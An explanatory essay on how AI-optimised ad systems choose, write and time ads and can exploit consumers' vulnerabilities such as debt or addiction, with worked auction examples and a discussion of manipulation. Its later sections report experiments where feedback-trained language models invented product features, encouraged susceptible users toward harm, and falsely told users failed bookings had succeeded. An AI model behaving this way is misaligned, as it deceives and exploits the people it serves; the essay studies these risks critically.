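# How AI-optimised personalised advertising can exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, and why hidden personalisation is the harder case

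## How does an advertising system choose an ad for one person?

Personalised advertising uses data about an individual to decide which ad she sees, how it is worded, when it appears or what it offers. Unlike a newspaper ad, which reaches everyone who buys the paper, it may reach a single person at a particular moment because of what she did online last week. It pays for most large social networks and much of the free web. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) cites a projection of $513 billion for worldwide spending on online ads in 2025, about 63% of all advertising revenue. Not all of that is personalised, but the biggest sellers of online ads choose them for each person, using software that learns from what people click and buy.

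The software is designed to get people to act on ads, whether or not acting benefits them. Researchers call a lasting trait or temporary state a decision-making vulnerability if it makes someone more likely than others to choose against their own considered interests. Typical cases are debt, grief, addiction and loneliness. If people with such a vulnerability also click more, the software can end up showing them the ads that harm them. This is harder to notice and resist when the personalisation is hidden, meaning that nobody tells the person that an ad depends on their data, which data it uses, or for what purpose. How serious either problem is depends on how the software picks an ad.

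### From an opened app to an ad

Suppose a woman opens Instagram and scrolls to a space for an ad. The app sends a request to the platform's servers, which have a fraction of a second to choose the ad.

An advertising system starts with signals about the person. For an advertiser who wants sales, these include past purchases, items the person put in a shopping cart and time spent on product pages, according to Jon Loomer (2025), a practitioner who explains Meta's ad system to advertisers. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that the company now takes in more context from both people's "organic" activity, meaning the ordinary posts and videos they look at, and their interactions with ads.

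The system then makes a shortlist, because far too many ads are live at any time for the servers to examine each one closely. A fast first stage drops ads whose advertisers have excluded her and keeps the ones that look promising. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* also describes a preliminary step, an internal auction that determines which of its customers' ads go on to compete for space on other sites.

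For each ad on the shortlist, a model then estimates the chance that this person will take the action the advertiser wants if she sees the ad now. This estimate is called the predicted action rate. The advertiser chooses the action beforehand, and it may be a click, a purchase, a sign-up or an app installation.

Then the ads compete. Dotidot's *Meta Ads auction*, a guide from an advertising software firm, gives Meta's ranking rule as roughly

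total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for one action. Marin Software's *How to structure for scale on Facebook* explains that the quality term draws on several sources, including feedback from people who view or hide the ad. Meta's *Bidding overview* for developers similarly describes an "effective bid" that combines the advertiser's bid and bidding strategy with the probability of the result the advertiser wants.

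Suppose a shoe shop bids $2 a click and the model estimates a 3% chance that the woman will click its ad. A lender bids $5, but the model estimates only a 1% chance that she will click. Leaving quality aside, showing her the shoe ad is worth $2 × 0.03 = 6 cents and showing her the loan ad is worth $5 × 0.01 = 5 cents, so the shoe shop wins with less than half the lender's bid. The platform multiplies the bid by the chance of a click because it is paid for clicks but has to choose which ad to display. At those bids, a thousand displays of the shoe ad would bring in $60 and a thousand of the loan ad $50.

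A small change could reverse the result. If the lender's quality score were worth two cents more than the shop's, the loan ad would win by seven cents to six. It would also win if the woman's predicted chance of clicking it rose above 1.2%. At 1.3%, it would be worth 6.5 cents, and she would see it instead of the shoe ad. The calculation doesn't include the reason for the rise, so the same increase has the same effect whether she is behind on her rent or planning a kitchen extension.

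The winning ad appears on her screen. The platform logs whether she scrolls past it, clicks on it, hides it or buys something two days later. This record becomes part of the data engineers use to retrain the model, so its estimates are slightly different for the next request.

### Training the click prediction

The log is like an enormous table in which each row records one display of one ad to one person. The columns describe the person, the ad and the moment, and the last column holds a 1 if the person clicked and a 0 if not. Training means adjusting a model until its predictions match that last column as closely as possible, then checking it on rows it was not trained on.

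Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, give the standard breakdown of the remaining error, in which the average squared gap between outcome and prediction is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. In the shoe example, suppose the true click rate for people like this woman is 3 in 100. A model that predicts 3% has an average squared error of 0.03 × 0.97² + 0.97 × 0.03² = 0.0291. A model that predicts 10% has an average squared error of 0.03 × 0.90² + 0.97 × 0.10² = 0.0340. The difference, 0.0049, is the squared bias, because the second model's prediction is seven percentage points too high. The remaining 0.0291 is noise, because nobody can tell from these columns which three people in the hundred will click. Variance is the variation in a model's predictions that comes from training on a limited sample.

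Adding rows to the data reduces the variance, while adding columns can explain some of what looked like noise. This is the commercial reason to know more about each person. Meta credited its newer models of user behaviour, together with its main ranking model, with 8.3% more ad clicks on Facebook and 15.7% more conversions, meaning purchases and other results that advertisers pay for.

The table, though, contains responses only to ads that won. Suppose the lender's 1% rests on a handful of displays and the true figure for people like this woman is 2%. The loan ad is then worth 10 cents, but a system that always shows the current leader will keep showing shoes and never collect the data to correct its estimate. Designers therefore make such systems explore by showing some ads whose value is still uncertain. By the current estimates, each trial of the loan ad costs the platform one cent. If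 the trials show that the true rate is 2%, each later display gains four cents. Across billions of displays, the cost of the trials is small relative to the possible gain. Exploration also means that a loan ad will sometimes reach a group of people no marketer ever proposed showing it to.

### Who will act, and whom the ad will cause to act

A predicted action rate is a forecast about people who see an ad. It does not measure what the ad did to them.

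Suppose one shopper has a 10% chance of buying running shoes this week without an ad and an 11% chance with one, while a second has a 1% chance without and a 4% chance with. A model trained on people who saw the ad will score them at 11% and 4% and rank the first shopper higher, even though the ad raises her chance of buying by one percentage point and the second shopper's by three. A shop that pays for every purchase after an ad would pay for eleven sales per hundred shoppers like the first, ten of which it would have made anyway.

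Statisticians mark the difference with an operator, do(·), which Judea Pearl introduced to separate setting a condition from merely observing it. Prediction estimates P(buy | person, saw the ad). The causal effect is

P(buy | person, do(show ad)) − P(buy | person, do(withhold ad))

and the reliable way to measure it is an experiment that withholds the ad from some people at random. For clicks the distinction hardly matters, since nobody can click on an ad that never appeared. For purchases, bets and loans it matters a great deal. A high predicted rate for casino ads among heavy gamblers may partly reflect bets they would have placed regardless, while a low rate elsewhere can include the one person whom the ad tipped back into gambling.

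Shmueli and Tafti point out that a company that sells predictions can make them more accurate by pushing people towards the predicted behaviour. By the usual error measures, this would look like a better model. They present this as a formal analysis of what platforms could do, not as new evidence that any platform does it.

### Four things that "personalised" can mean

People use the word for several different choices, which different parties make.

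| What depends on the person | Who usually decides | With the shoe shop |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting: who is eligible | The advertiser | The shop asks for women aged 25 to 40 who follow running pages |
| Delivery: who, among those eligible, gets the ad | The platform | The ad goes to the women with the highest predicted click rates |
| Content: what the ad contains | The advertiser or a model | One woman reads about a discount, another about marathons |
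| Timing: when it appears | Mostly the platform | The ad arrives at eleven at night and not at breakfast |

Public debate has mostly been about targeting, perhaps because a marketer writes down the target audience and can be asked about it. But the platform also chooses who sees an ad. Even if the shop asks to reach every adult in the country, the budget covers only some of them, so the platform uses a model to rank them and picks a particular set. This automated choice, made to maximise a predicted action, is called delivery optimisation, and it can happen without anyone at the shop knowing which people it favours.

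There is less public evidence about how these systems time ads. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said on the Meta call that the company was improving its systems to show ads "at the optimal time and location". She was discussing how many ads to mix in among ordinary posts, which is narrower than choosing an hour when a person is vulnerable. But a predicted action rate that takes the time of day as an input can also help to pick such hours.

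### Ads written by a model that learned from clicks

Content was long the least automated of the four, until generative advertising, in which an AI model creates the text, images or conversation. The most informative field trial of generative advertising comes from Meta.

In November 2023, Meta gave advertisers a tool that suggests rewordings of an ad's text. Advertisers can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions at once. The language model behind the tool was first trained to imitate sample ads rewritten by a larger model, and later also by paid writers, following instructions such as "make actionable" or "empathize". Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, then trained the model further using data on clicks.

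The researchers started with old campaigns in which an advertiser had tried several wordings with the same image, title and targeting. In each pair of wordings, they marked the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of displays that lead to a click) as better. They used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any ad text a score, r. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that text A beats text B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so if A scores one point higher, it should win about 73% of the time. They also tried predicting the click-through rate directly, but that version was worse at ranking similar texts.

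The second stage was reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The language model writes an ad, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring texts become more likely. The training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y)

Here x is the advertiser's text and y is the rewrite. KL measures how far the model has drifted from its earlier way of writing, and β and α set the strength of the two penalties. Without the length penalty, the model tended to write ads that were too long. The formula rewards only a higher predicted click rate.

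The trial ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either the new model, AdLlama, or the best imitation model, and the advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations in total. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1% (p = 0.0296, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the models were equally good). The estimate is imprecise, and given its standard error, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%.

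Both groups had an AI tool, so the trial does not compare AI-written ads with human-written ones. The AdLlama group also created more variations, 19.9 per advertiser compared with 16.8, so some of the gain may come from giving the delivery system more versions to choose from. The trial used clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Its main outcomes did not include whether people who clicked went on to buy, or were glad they had.

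AdLlama didn't write for individuals either. Its rewards were averages over thousands of viewers, so it learned what works on Facebook users in general. It also learned from only a single batch of past data. Both limits look temporary. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training, which would let the model explore formats that no advertiser had tried, and they name personalised email campaigns as an easy extension of the method.

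### How much of this ran automatically by late 2026

In the 2024 trial, an advertiser still had to pick each line before it ran. By the third quarter of 2025, advertisers on Meta seeking sales, app installations or customer leads could automate the whole campaign from the start, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*. They could do this with Advantage+, a suite that can choose the audience, place the ads and divide the budget.

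*Meta AI bets supercharge marketing efficiency costs*, published by Marketing Dive, reported that revenue through Meta's end-to-end AI ad tools was running at more than $60 billion a year in that same quarter. By mid-2026 Meta reported an annual rate of over $75 billion, in a quarter when its total advertising revenue was $59.4 billion. If the two figures are comparable, a little under a third of its ad revenue came through these tools. More than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads. Meta had also begun to replace part of the system that produces the shortlist. The older system scored ads one by one, while the new Generative Recommender uses language models to analyse ads and a person's preferences together and predict the best ad for that person.

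In October 2026, Meta announced that its business assistant, a chat tool for advertisers, would be able to produce creative material, update targeting and change an ad's budget (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*). *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes* (Meio & Mensagem, 2026) described tools that let advertisers set up campaigns by conversation, find audiences by describing them in ordinary language, and turn still images into video ads. Meta's reported goal for the end of 2026 was a system in which an advertiser supplies a product image and a budget and the AI does everything else (Campaign Asia, *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026*, citing The Wall Street Journal). In summer 2026, most revenue still came from outside the end-to-end tools, so the ordinary campaign did not yet work this way.

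Some advertisers have been given more automation than they asked for. The online bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its Meta ads that nobody at the company had made, because an account update had switched on a generative feature. Rijo (2026) reports this in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, along with a change in Meta's terms. As the trade magazine Adweek reads the new terms, they make advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever the AI creates or alters, though Rijo could not check the wording. If Adweek is right, advertisers may be responsible for ads they didn't write, shown to people they didn't choose.

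These figures about Meta come from the company itself, and outsiders have few ways of testing them. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) found that recent improvements in the online advertising market's transparency were piecemeal and too small to let advertisers and publishers make informed decisions about where their money goes. According to the study, the growing use of AI could also make the market's existing harms worse.

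## How can an optimiser exploit a weakness that nobody told it to look for?

An ad system can get more clicks by showing people things they want, or by reaching them when they are tired, lonely or short of money and likely to click on something they will regret. It can learn to exploit these weaknesses even if its designers don't intend it and the software has no variable for tiredness or debt. It needs only data that contains some trace of the weakness and a reward that counts a regretted click as a success.

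### Weaknesses, and ads that fit them

Some decision-making vulnerabilities are cognitive biases that nearly everyone has. Present bias, for instance, is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Economists often model it with a factor, β, that shrinks every cost and benefit that isn't immediate. Suppose a woman with a β of 0.7 would get $80 worth of use from a $100 sofa. If she has to pay on the spot, she doesn't buy it. If an ad offers her the sofa today with nothing to pay until next month, the bill feels like 0.7 × $100 = $70, and she buys it. If she had considered the same deal a week earlier, the sofa and the bill would both have been in the future, so they would have felt like $56 and $70, and she would have said no.

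Limited attention is just as common. An ad for a free trial can exploit it by filling the headline with "free" and putting the $15 monthly charge in grey type underneath. Anchoring is the tendency to judge a number against the first one seen. "Was $200, now $89" makes $89 look cheap, even if nobody ever paid $200.

Dispositional vulnerabilities are lasting traits of particular people, such as impulsivity or an addiction. In *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023) match several such traits with settings in which they matter, such as low impulse control with in-game purchases, and the heightened risk-taking of bipolar disorder with online gambling. An ad for extra lives shown just after a player loses a level could exploit low impulse control, and a free bet could exploit heightened risk-taking. Such conditions often occur together.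 In one clinical study they cite, 29% of depressed patients also had an impulse control disorder.

Situational vulnerabilities depend on a person's circumstances at the time. A man whose rent is due tomorrow can be vulnerable to an ad for cash in ten minutes, and a widow to an offer of sessions with a medium in the week after the funeral. Fatigue makes one-tap checkout more dangerous at one in the morning than at noon, and the best customers for a paid companion app may be people who are alone on a Saturday night. Most of these people would not be on any list of vulnerable groups, since someone healthy and solvent can be vulnerable for only a fortnight.

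This has led some scholars to stop treating vulnerable consumers as a separate group. Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, argue that online markets put everyone in a state of "digital vulnerability". They start from the persuasion profile, a set of estimates of which kinds of influence work best on one individual. One shopper responds to "only two left" and another to "4,000 people bought this". Since a seller can build such a profile of anyone, it can look for anyone's weak points. Helberger and colleagues call this vulnerability architectural, because it is built into defaults and screen designs. They also call it relational, because an app gathers information about its user over months, and data-driven, because sellers constantly test what works. The OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) similarly concludes that most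 if not all consumers may increasingly experience vulnerability.

The legal scholar Norbert Reich has objected to stretching the idea this far, arguing that the law should distinguish vulnerability from the ordinary weakness of consumers. Martha Fineman, whose theory of universal vulnerability Helberger and colleagues draw on, also accepts that some people are more vulnerable than others. This matters for advertising because a lapse that costs a well-off person $30 may leave someone in debt unable to pay the rent. But Reich's objection does not refute the point most relevant to ad systems, that the people at risk next week are not a fixed group that anyone could name today.

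### What behaviour and conversations reveal

A company can set out to infer something private. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (Zard, 2024) recounts the best-known case, which made headlines in 2012. The US retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who had told it they were pregnant, used those purchases to build a "pregnancy prediction" score, and sent booklets about nappies to other customers whose shopping looked similar.

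Since then researchers have inferred much more from digital traces. Strümke and colleagues review studies that predict personality from social media posts and smartphone use, and others that look for signs of depression in text messages, broken sleep or reduced movement. Passing states such as a bad mood have proved harder to recognise than lasting traits. Many of the studies also train their models on online behaviour that stands in for a diagnosis, and these models perform poorly on people whom clinicians have assessed.

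That would be a serious fault in a medical test, but an ad system can use a much weaker signal. The lender beat the shoe shop when the woman's chance of clicking rose only from 1% to just over 1.2%, and a signal far too weak to diagnose anyone could produce that rise.

The ads people see can reveal some of their private traits. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Baiyu Chen and colleagues at two Australian universities gave language models only the ads that people had seen and asked for a profile of each person. The data covered about 435,000 Facebook ads shown to 891 users, according to *The ads you see reveal a lot about you*, by the Australian consumer group CHOICE. The models inferred traits such as age, education, employment status and political preference as well as or better than human analysts, at 1/223 of the cost and 52 times the speed. The big platforms restrict advertisers'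 use of several sensitive categories, but the ads still carried information about such traits. Some of that information may come from advertisers' own targeting rather than from delivery optimisation. Inferring a stable trait such as education also doesn't show that ads reveal a temporary state, such as having had a bad night.

People tell chatbots things that their clicks can only suggest. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT's memory, a feature that stores notes about a user for later conversations. Eighty regular users, recruited online, requested their data under EU privacy law and donated it. The researchers found 2,050 stored notes, spread across 65 of the users. Of these notes, 84 (4%) followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT created the other 96% without such a request.

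Of the notes, 52% recorded something psychological, such as a wish, a plan, a feeling or a belief. One recorded that the user had been lonely at times, despite having friends and family, and wanted more companionship. Another recorded that marijuana helped the user slow down, and a third that the user relied on ChatGPT for advice because doctors and money were scarce. Health information was in memory for 35% of the participants, although OpenAI's policy is not to store such details unless a user asks.

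In October 2026 a widely shared post turned this into a claim that ChatGPT secretly writes a psychological profile of every user. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) pointed out that the findings concern entries in one data set, and that users can have controls over memory even if they didn't ask for each entry. Most of the psychological notes are also less intimate than the word "psychological" suggests. Nearly three quarters include a wish or preference, which can be mundane, and about one in seven includes an emotion, or roughly 150 of the 2,050 notes overall. A language model sorted the notes, and it matched human annotators only 74% of the time on the legal categories of personal data, so the health figure is approximate.

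The notes were mostly faithful. In a second check, 77% restated or summarised what the user had written, another 14% followed from it, and 9% had weak support or none. One user who asked for bands like Nirvana got the entry "User likes Nirvana." Dash and colleagues did not study whether anyone used the notes to choose ads. They do show that a system built to be helpful in conversation will write down, in plain language, the kind of fact that an ad system otherwise has to infer from the time of day and the user's clicks.

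### A click can be a mistake

Suppose the woman from the auction has just gone overdrawn and opens Instagram at 11.40 at night. The shoe shop still bids $2 a click and the lender $5, but her chance of clicking on the loan ad has risen from 1% to 1.5%. We can see why that could be bad for her by separating the clicks she would stand by the next morning from those she would regret.

| | On an ordinary afternoon | At 11.40 pm, after the overdraft |
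|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loan click she would stand by | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Chance of a loan click she would regret | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Total chance of a loan click | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Value of showing the loan ad | 5 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Value of showing the shoe ad | 6 cents | 6 cents |

The loan ad now wins, although in this example her real interest in a loan hasn't changed. The whole increase comes from clicks she will regret, which the platform can't distinguish from other clicks because its log records both as 1. Making regretted clicks more likely therefore raises the score as much as making the ad more useful.

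The log might hold the hour, the number of times she has opened the app since dinner, and a visit to a web page about overdraft fees. If people with that combination clicked on loan ads more often in the past, training will raise the estimated chance that the next person who shows it will click. The platform can therefore reach people in financial trouble without a column for distress or access to their bank balances. No marketer has to think of these signs and write them down, because the model learns the pattern from past clicks.

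There is a limit to this, which Strümke and colleagues state with a theorem from information theory. If V is the vulnerability, X the data and S the score that a model computes from X, then

I(V; S) ≤ I(V; X)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In words, the score can't contain more information about her troubles than the data did. If the columns look the same on nights with and without an overdraft, no amount of training will tell those nights apart. But the theorem is little comfort to a company that hopes to solve the problem by deleting a sensitive column. As long as the hour, the app openings and the web visit remain, most of the information may remain too.

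The woman may need a loan, though, and her bank may charge more for the overdraft than the lender would. In that case, the higher click rate at 11.40 pm reflects a useful, well-timed ad. The auction doesn't account for why people click, so a rise in clicks at a vulnerable moment doesn't prove exploitation, but the system's success isn't evidence against it either.

Advertisers can only partly separate the two kinds of click by using other data. They have a reason to try, since a lender who pays $5 for an accidental tap gets nothing for it. Training on purchases instead of clicks removes accidental taps, but it still counts regretted loans as successes, along with the bets a gambler places after promising himself to stop. Feedback from people who hide an ad captures only their annoyance in the first few seconds. Borrowers may not regret a loan until months later, and by then no data connects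 their regret to the ad.

Strümke and colleagues describe the same process for ordinary posts. A person with depression may spend longer on sad and hopeless content. A recommender trained to maximise engagement will then show them more of it, which may deepen the depression while engagement rises. The same software, working in the same way, harmlessly shows more taco recipes to a fan of Mexican food.

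Strümke and colleagues propose several ways to check whether a model has learned to detect a vulnerability by accident. An auditor could run data on people with low impulse control and a comparison group through an advertising model, and see whether the first group scores higher as likely buyers. An auditor could also test whether a neural network's internal activity separates the two groups. These checks need data on people already known to be vulnerable. Strümke and colleagues think collecting such data would be too risky and suggest using artificial records instead. The audit would also have the same problem as the example of the overdrawn woman, because a higher score shows that the model treats a group differently, but not whether the ads benefit its members.

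### When better data helps the buyer, and when it harms her

People learn from bad purchases, which may keep the problem small. If a game turns out to be dull, the player stops paying, and the platform that pushed it loses a customer. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of when this protection holds. The paper is purely theoretical and uses no data from real platforms.

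In the model, a platform offers a shopper one product at a time and sets the price. Each product is either good, and worth 1 to her, or bad, and worth 0, and she learns which by using it. Only bad products produce bad news, normally at an average rate γ, so a single piece of bad news proves that the product is bad. Some bad products start out "glossy", meaning that something about them hides their faults and no bad news arrives until the gloss wears off. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of mobile games such as Candy Crush and FarmVille, whose polished graphics and early wins are followed by charges inside the game. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average.

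Before AI, the platform knows no more than the shopper does. With AI, it learns from data on similar users which products are glossy for someone like her. She doesn't realise that it knows this, so she infers nothing from what it offers her.

Suppose a consumer thinks that each of two games has a 60% chance of being good, and that half of all bad games, but no good ones, start out glossy. A good game is worth $1 to her and a bad one nothing. The platform can charge her exactly what she expects a game to be worth, so both start at 60 cents. The platform knows from its data that game B is glossy and therefore bad. It also knows that game A is not glossy, which raises A's chance of being good to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%.

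Suppose first that gloss never wears off, and that bad news about other bad games arrives about once a month. If the platform offers B, she plays for weeks without any bad news and takes the silence as a good sign. After t months, her estimate that B is good is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5e^−t))

which comes to 73% after two months. The price rises with it, for a game that is worth nothing. Game A has a one-in-four chance of being bad, and if it is, she will soon find out and stop paying for it.

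If the platform discounts future income at a rate of 1 a month, it earns an average of 66.9 cents by offering B first and 66.6 cents by offering A first, so it offers B first. The shopper then loses 67 cents, when she would have gained 8 cents with A first. The platform gains about a third of a cent from a choice that leaves her 75 cents worse off.

Now suppose that gloss vanishes at once. Bad news about B arrives as fast as about any other bad game, so B stops being a safe source of income. Offering A first then earns the platform 70.6 cents, and offering B first earns 68.2. The same knowledge about gloss now benefits her, because the platform uses it to steer her towards the game that is probably good.

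Acemoglu and colleagues prove both results in general. When ρ is large enough, better data raises both the platform's profit and the shopper's expected welfare. When ρ is small enough, profit still rises, but her welfare falls, and so does the total of the two. This suggests that the worst cases in advertising will be products whose faults take a long time to show, such as loans, subscriptions, supplements and gambling, rather than products like shoes, where the buyer notices a bad fit within a day.

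A larger choice of products can leave the shopper worse off. In the example, each game has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance of being glossy, so a platform with ten games has at least one glossy game 89% of the time. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that an extra product lowers the shopper's expected welfare if gloss is long-lived, her initial opinions of the products are similar, and there are already enough products. Ali Makhdoumi, in an interview for Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, called this a "double whammy", in which the platform moves a customer on to another product when she finally sees through the first. He doubted that competition would help, since each platform she joins could exploit the same data.

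The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the platform sets the price and takes all of the gain the shopper expects. An ad platform doesn't usually set the price of what it advertises, so the model probably overstates the losses for ordinary goods. The second is that the shopper never asks herself why she is seeing this game. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if she did, she might treat any surprising offer as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could then make no use of what it knows. The harm in the model therefore depends on her not knowing what the platform knows, as well as on the platform's data.

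### Models trained on approval

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform can tell which products are glossy and will act on that knowledge. In two laboratory experiments with a setup closer to the auction, researchers rewarded a language model for people's reactions and observed what it learned to do.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches. They used 1,024 descriptions of electronic goods from Amazon for training and another 1,024 for testing. For each product the model wrote two pitches, and twenty simulated customers chose between them. The customers were also language models, each with its own short biography. In the simpler of two methods, they then trained the seller on the pitch that most customers preferred. In the other, they also trained it to predict what the customers had thought of both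 pitches. El and Zou instructed the seller to stick to the facts.

Training made Llama's pitches more persuasive. With either method, they beat the untrained model's pitches in about 56% of contests, where 50% would be a tie. Real people responded similarly, choosing the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Some of the new pitches were also less true. For a watch case whose description gave no material, the untrained model didn't mention one, but the model trained with the simpler method mentioned "high-quality materials", and the one trained with the other method described the case as soft and flexible silicone.

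El and Zou summarise the sales result as a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different training methods, and the second is a relative increase in something rare. Another language model, used as a detector, found misrepresentation in 2.28% of Llama's pitches before training and 2.60% afterwards, an increase of about three pitches in a thousand. In two of the detector's three runs, the rate was 2.54% both before and after, so there is little evidence that this training changed how often Llama's pitches contained misrepresentation.

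Other parts of the experiment are more convincing. When El and Zou described the simulated customers by age, income and education instead of by biography, misrepresentation by the same model rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, with an increase in every run. With the original customers, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% under the simpler method, although its sales barely improved. The results support the modest claim that a model rewarded for winning customers can begin to make things up, even when instructed not to. But no money changed hands and every simulated customer saw the same pitch, so the experiment is evidence about generative advertising in general, not about the exploitation of one person's weakness.

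The closest demonstration of this is an older study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, in which Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and is very weak by the standards of 2026. In one setting it played a therapist, and users told it that they wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning that they gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them, while the others rewarded sound advice. The chatbot could read a few lines of background about each user, which differed between the two groups. These lines might imply that the user was dependent on the therapist and easily convinced, or that the user was independent.

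After a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged the gameable users and gave the rest appropriate advice, although nobody had instructed it to treat the groups differently. This happened even when only 2% of users were gameable. It also happened when the background text didn't say those users were gullible but distinguished them from the rest in other ways.

A rough calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 98% of users reward sound advice and 2% reward encouragement, and each gives one point for the kind of answer they reward and nothing for the other. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice scores 0.98 on average, and one that encourages everyone scores 0.02. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart scores 1.00, so training favours telling them apart, and doing so doesn't lower the score from the other 98%. A platform that ranks ads separately for each person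 is in the same position. It can gain from a message that works on only a few susceptible people without losing anything with everyone else.

Williams and colleagues list some ordinary reasons why people reward a system that harms them. People like to hear that they are right, they rate an answer before its effects appear, and they often can't see what the system has done. In another setting, the chatbot's attempt to book a ticket failed, and because users couldn't see the error, it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. A click on an ad has much the same defects as a rating, but unlike people giving ratings, people who click don't think they are judging the ad.

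The comparison with advertising has limits. Williams and colleagues simulated users with language models and decided how the gameable ones would respond. They didn't run a trial with real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. The experiment shows what training does if such people exist and leave recognisable traces, but it can't show how many are on Facebook or how clear their traces would be. The chatbot could also write anything, whereas a system that ranks finished ads can only choose among those that advertisers supply. Neither experiment includes a bid, a budget, a platform's rules on gambling or loan ads, or a regulator, all of which affect what a real person sees.

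The behaviour was hard to detect and remove, which may be the most practical finding. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training, up to three quarters of the data, which improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but the booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and started talking users out of the trip instead.

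## When does a relevant ad become a manipulative one?

People regret many purchases that they made freely and with all the facts, so regret doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the buyer. Philosophers have tried to define manipulation since at least the 1970s and still disagree. Most distinguish it from rational persuasion, which gives someone reasons she can weigh, and from coercion, which leaves her no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) describes rival accounts of what lies between the two, which define manipulation as bypassing a person's reasoning, tricking her, or pressuring her.

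The accounts are easier to compare on particular ads. Assume that the following four contain no false statements, so that none is simple fraud.

- A woman searches for running shoes and sees ads for running shoes all week.
- A shop infers from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, which she has told nobody, and shows her ads for prams.
- A lender's ad reaches a woman at 11.40 pm, just after she has gone overdrawn.
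- A man who has promised himself to stop gambling receives a free $20 bet.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as a hidden influence on someone's decision-making. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it, or if it defeats an assumption she can usually rely on, as when an ad looks like a news article. Manipulators typically exploit a weakness, and the influence is more worrying the more closely they tailor it to one person, but the definition requires only that the influence be hidden.

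Susser and colleagues support this with two stories about someone who loves martinis and ought not to drink. In one, her friends parade martinis in front of her until she gives in. She knows what they are doing and can take it into account, so the decision is still hers, even if it is a bad one. In the other, friends hear that she plans an evening of drinking. They know she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. She stays sober, which she thinks is the better choice. Susser and colleagues still say these friends manipulated her, because she was carrying out a plan she knew nothing about.

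By this standard the shoe ad is harmless. The woman searched for shoes, and she can guess that this is why she keeps seeing ads for them. The loan ad is different because she can see that it is for a loan, but not that she was shown it because of her overdraft. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case at Uber, which sent drivers messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330" when they tried to stop work. They don't consider these messages manipulative, since drivers can see what the company is trying to do. They would worry if Uber secretly matched the earnings goals to drivers' unpaid bills.

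On this account, the pram ad is manipulative if the shop conceals its inference, for instance by placing the prams among garden chairs so that they seem to be there by chance. The free bet is a more awkward case, because it is manipulative only if the bookmaker hides something, such as having picked the evening when the man was most likely to give in. If the bookmaker openly sends a free bet to every former customer, the man knows what it is for and is in the same position as the drinker whose friends paraded the martinis.

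Many people would call the open offer manipulative too. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, uses similar cases to argue that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one, borrowed from the philosopher Moti Gorin, an employee drinks in front of a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic and describes the pleasures of drunkenness to her. He makes no secret of wanting her to relapse and lose a promotion. In another, Zaire, a marketing expert with no plans to have children, sees more and more ads for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows how the targeting works and does her best to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision. Klenk finds it especially pernicious that the ads work on someone who understands them.

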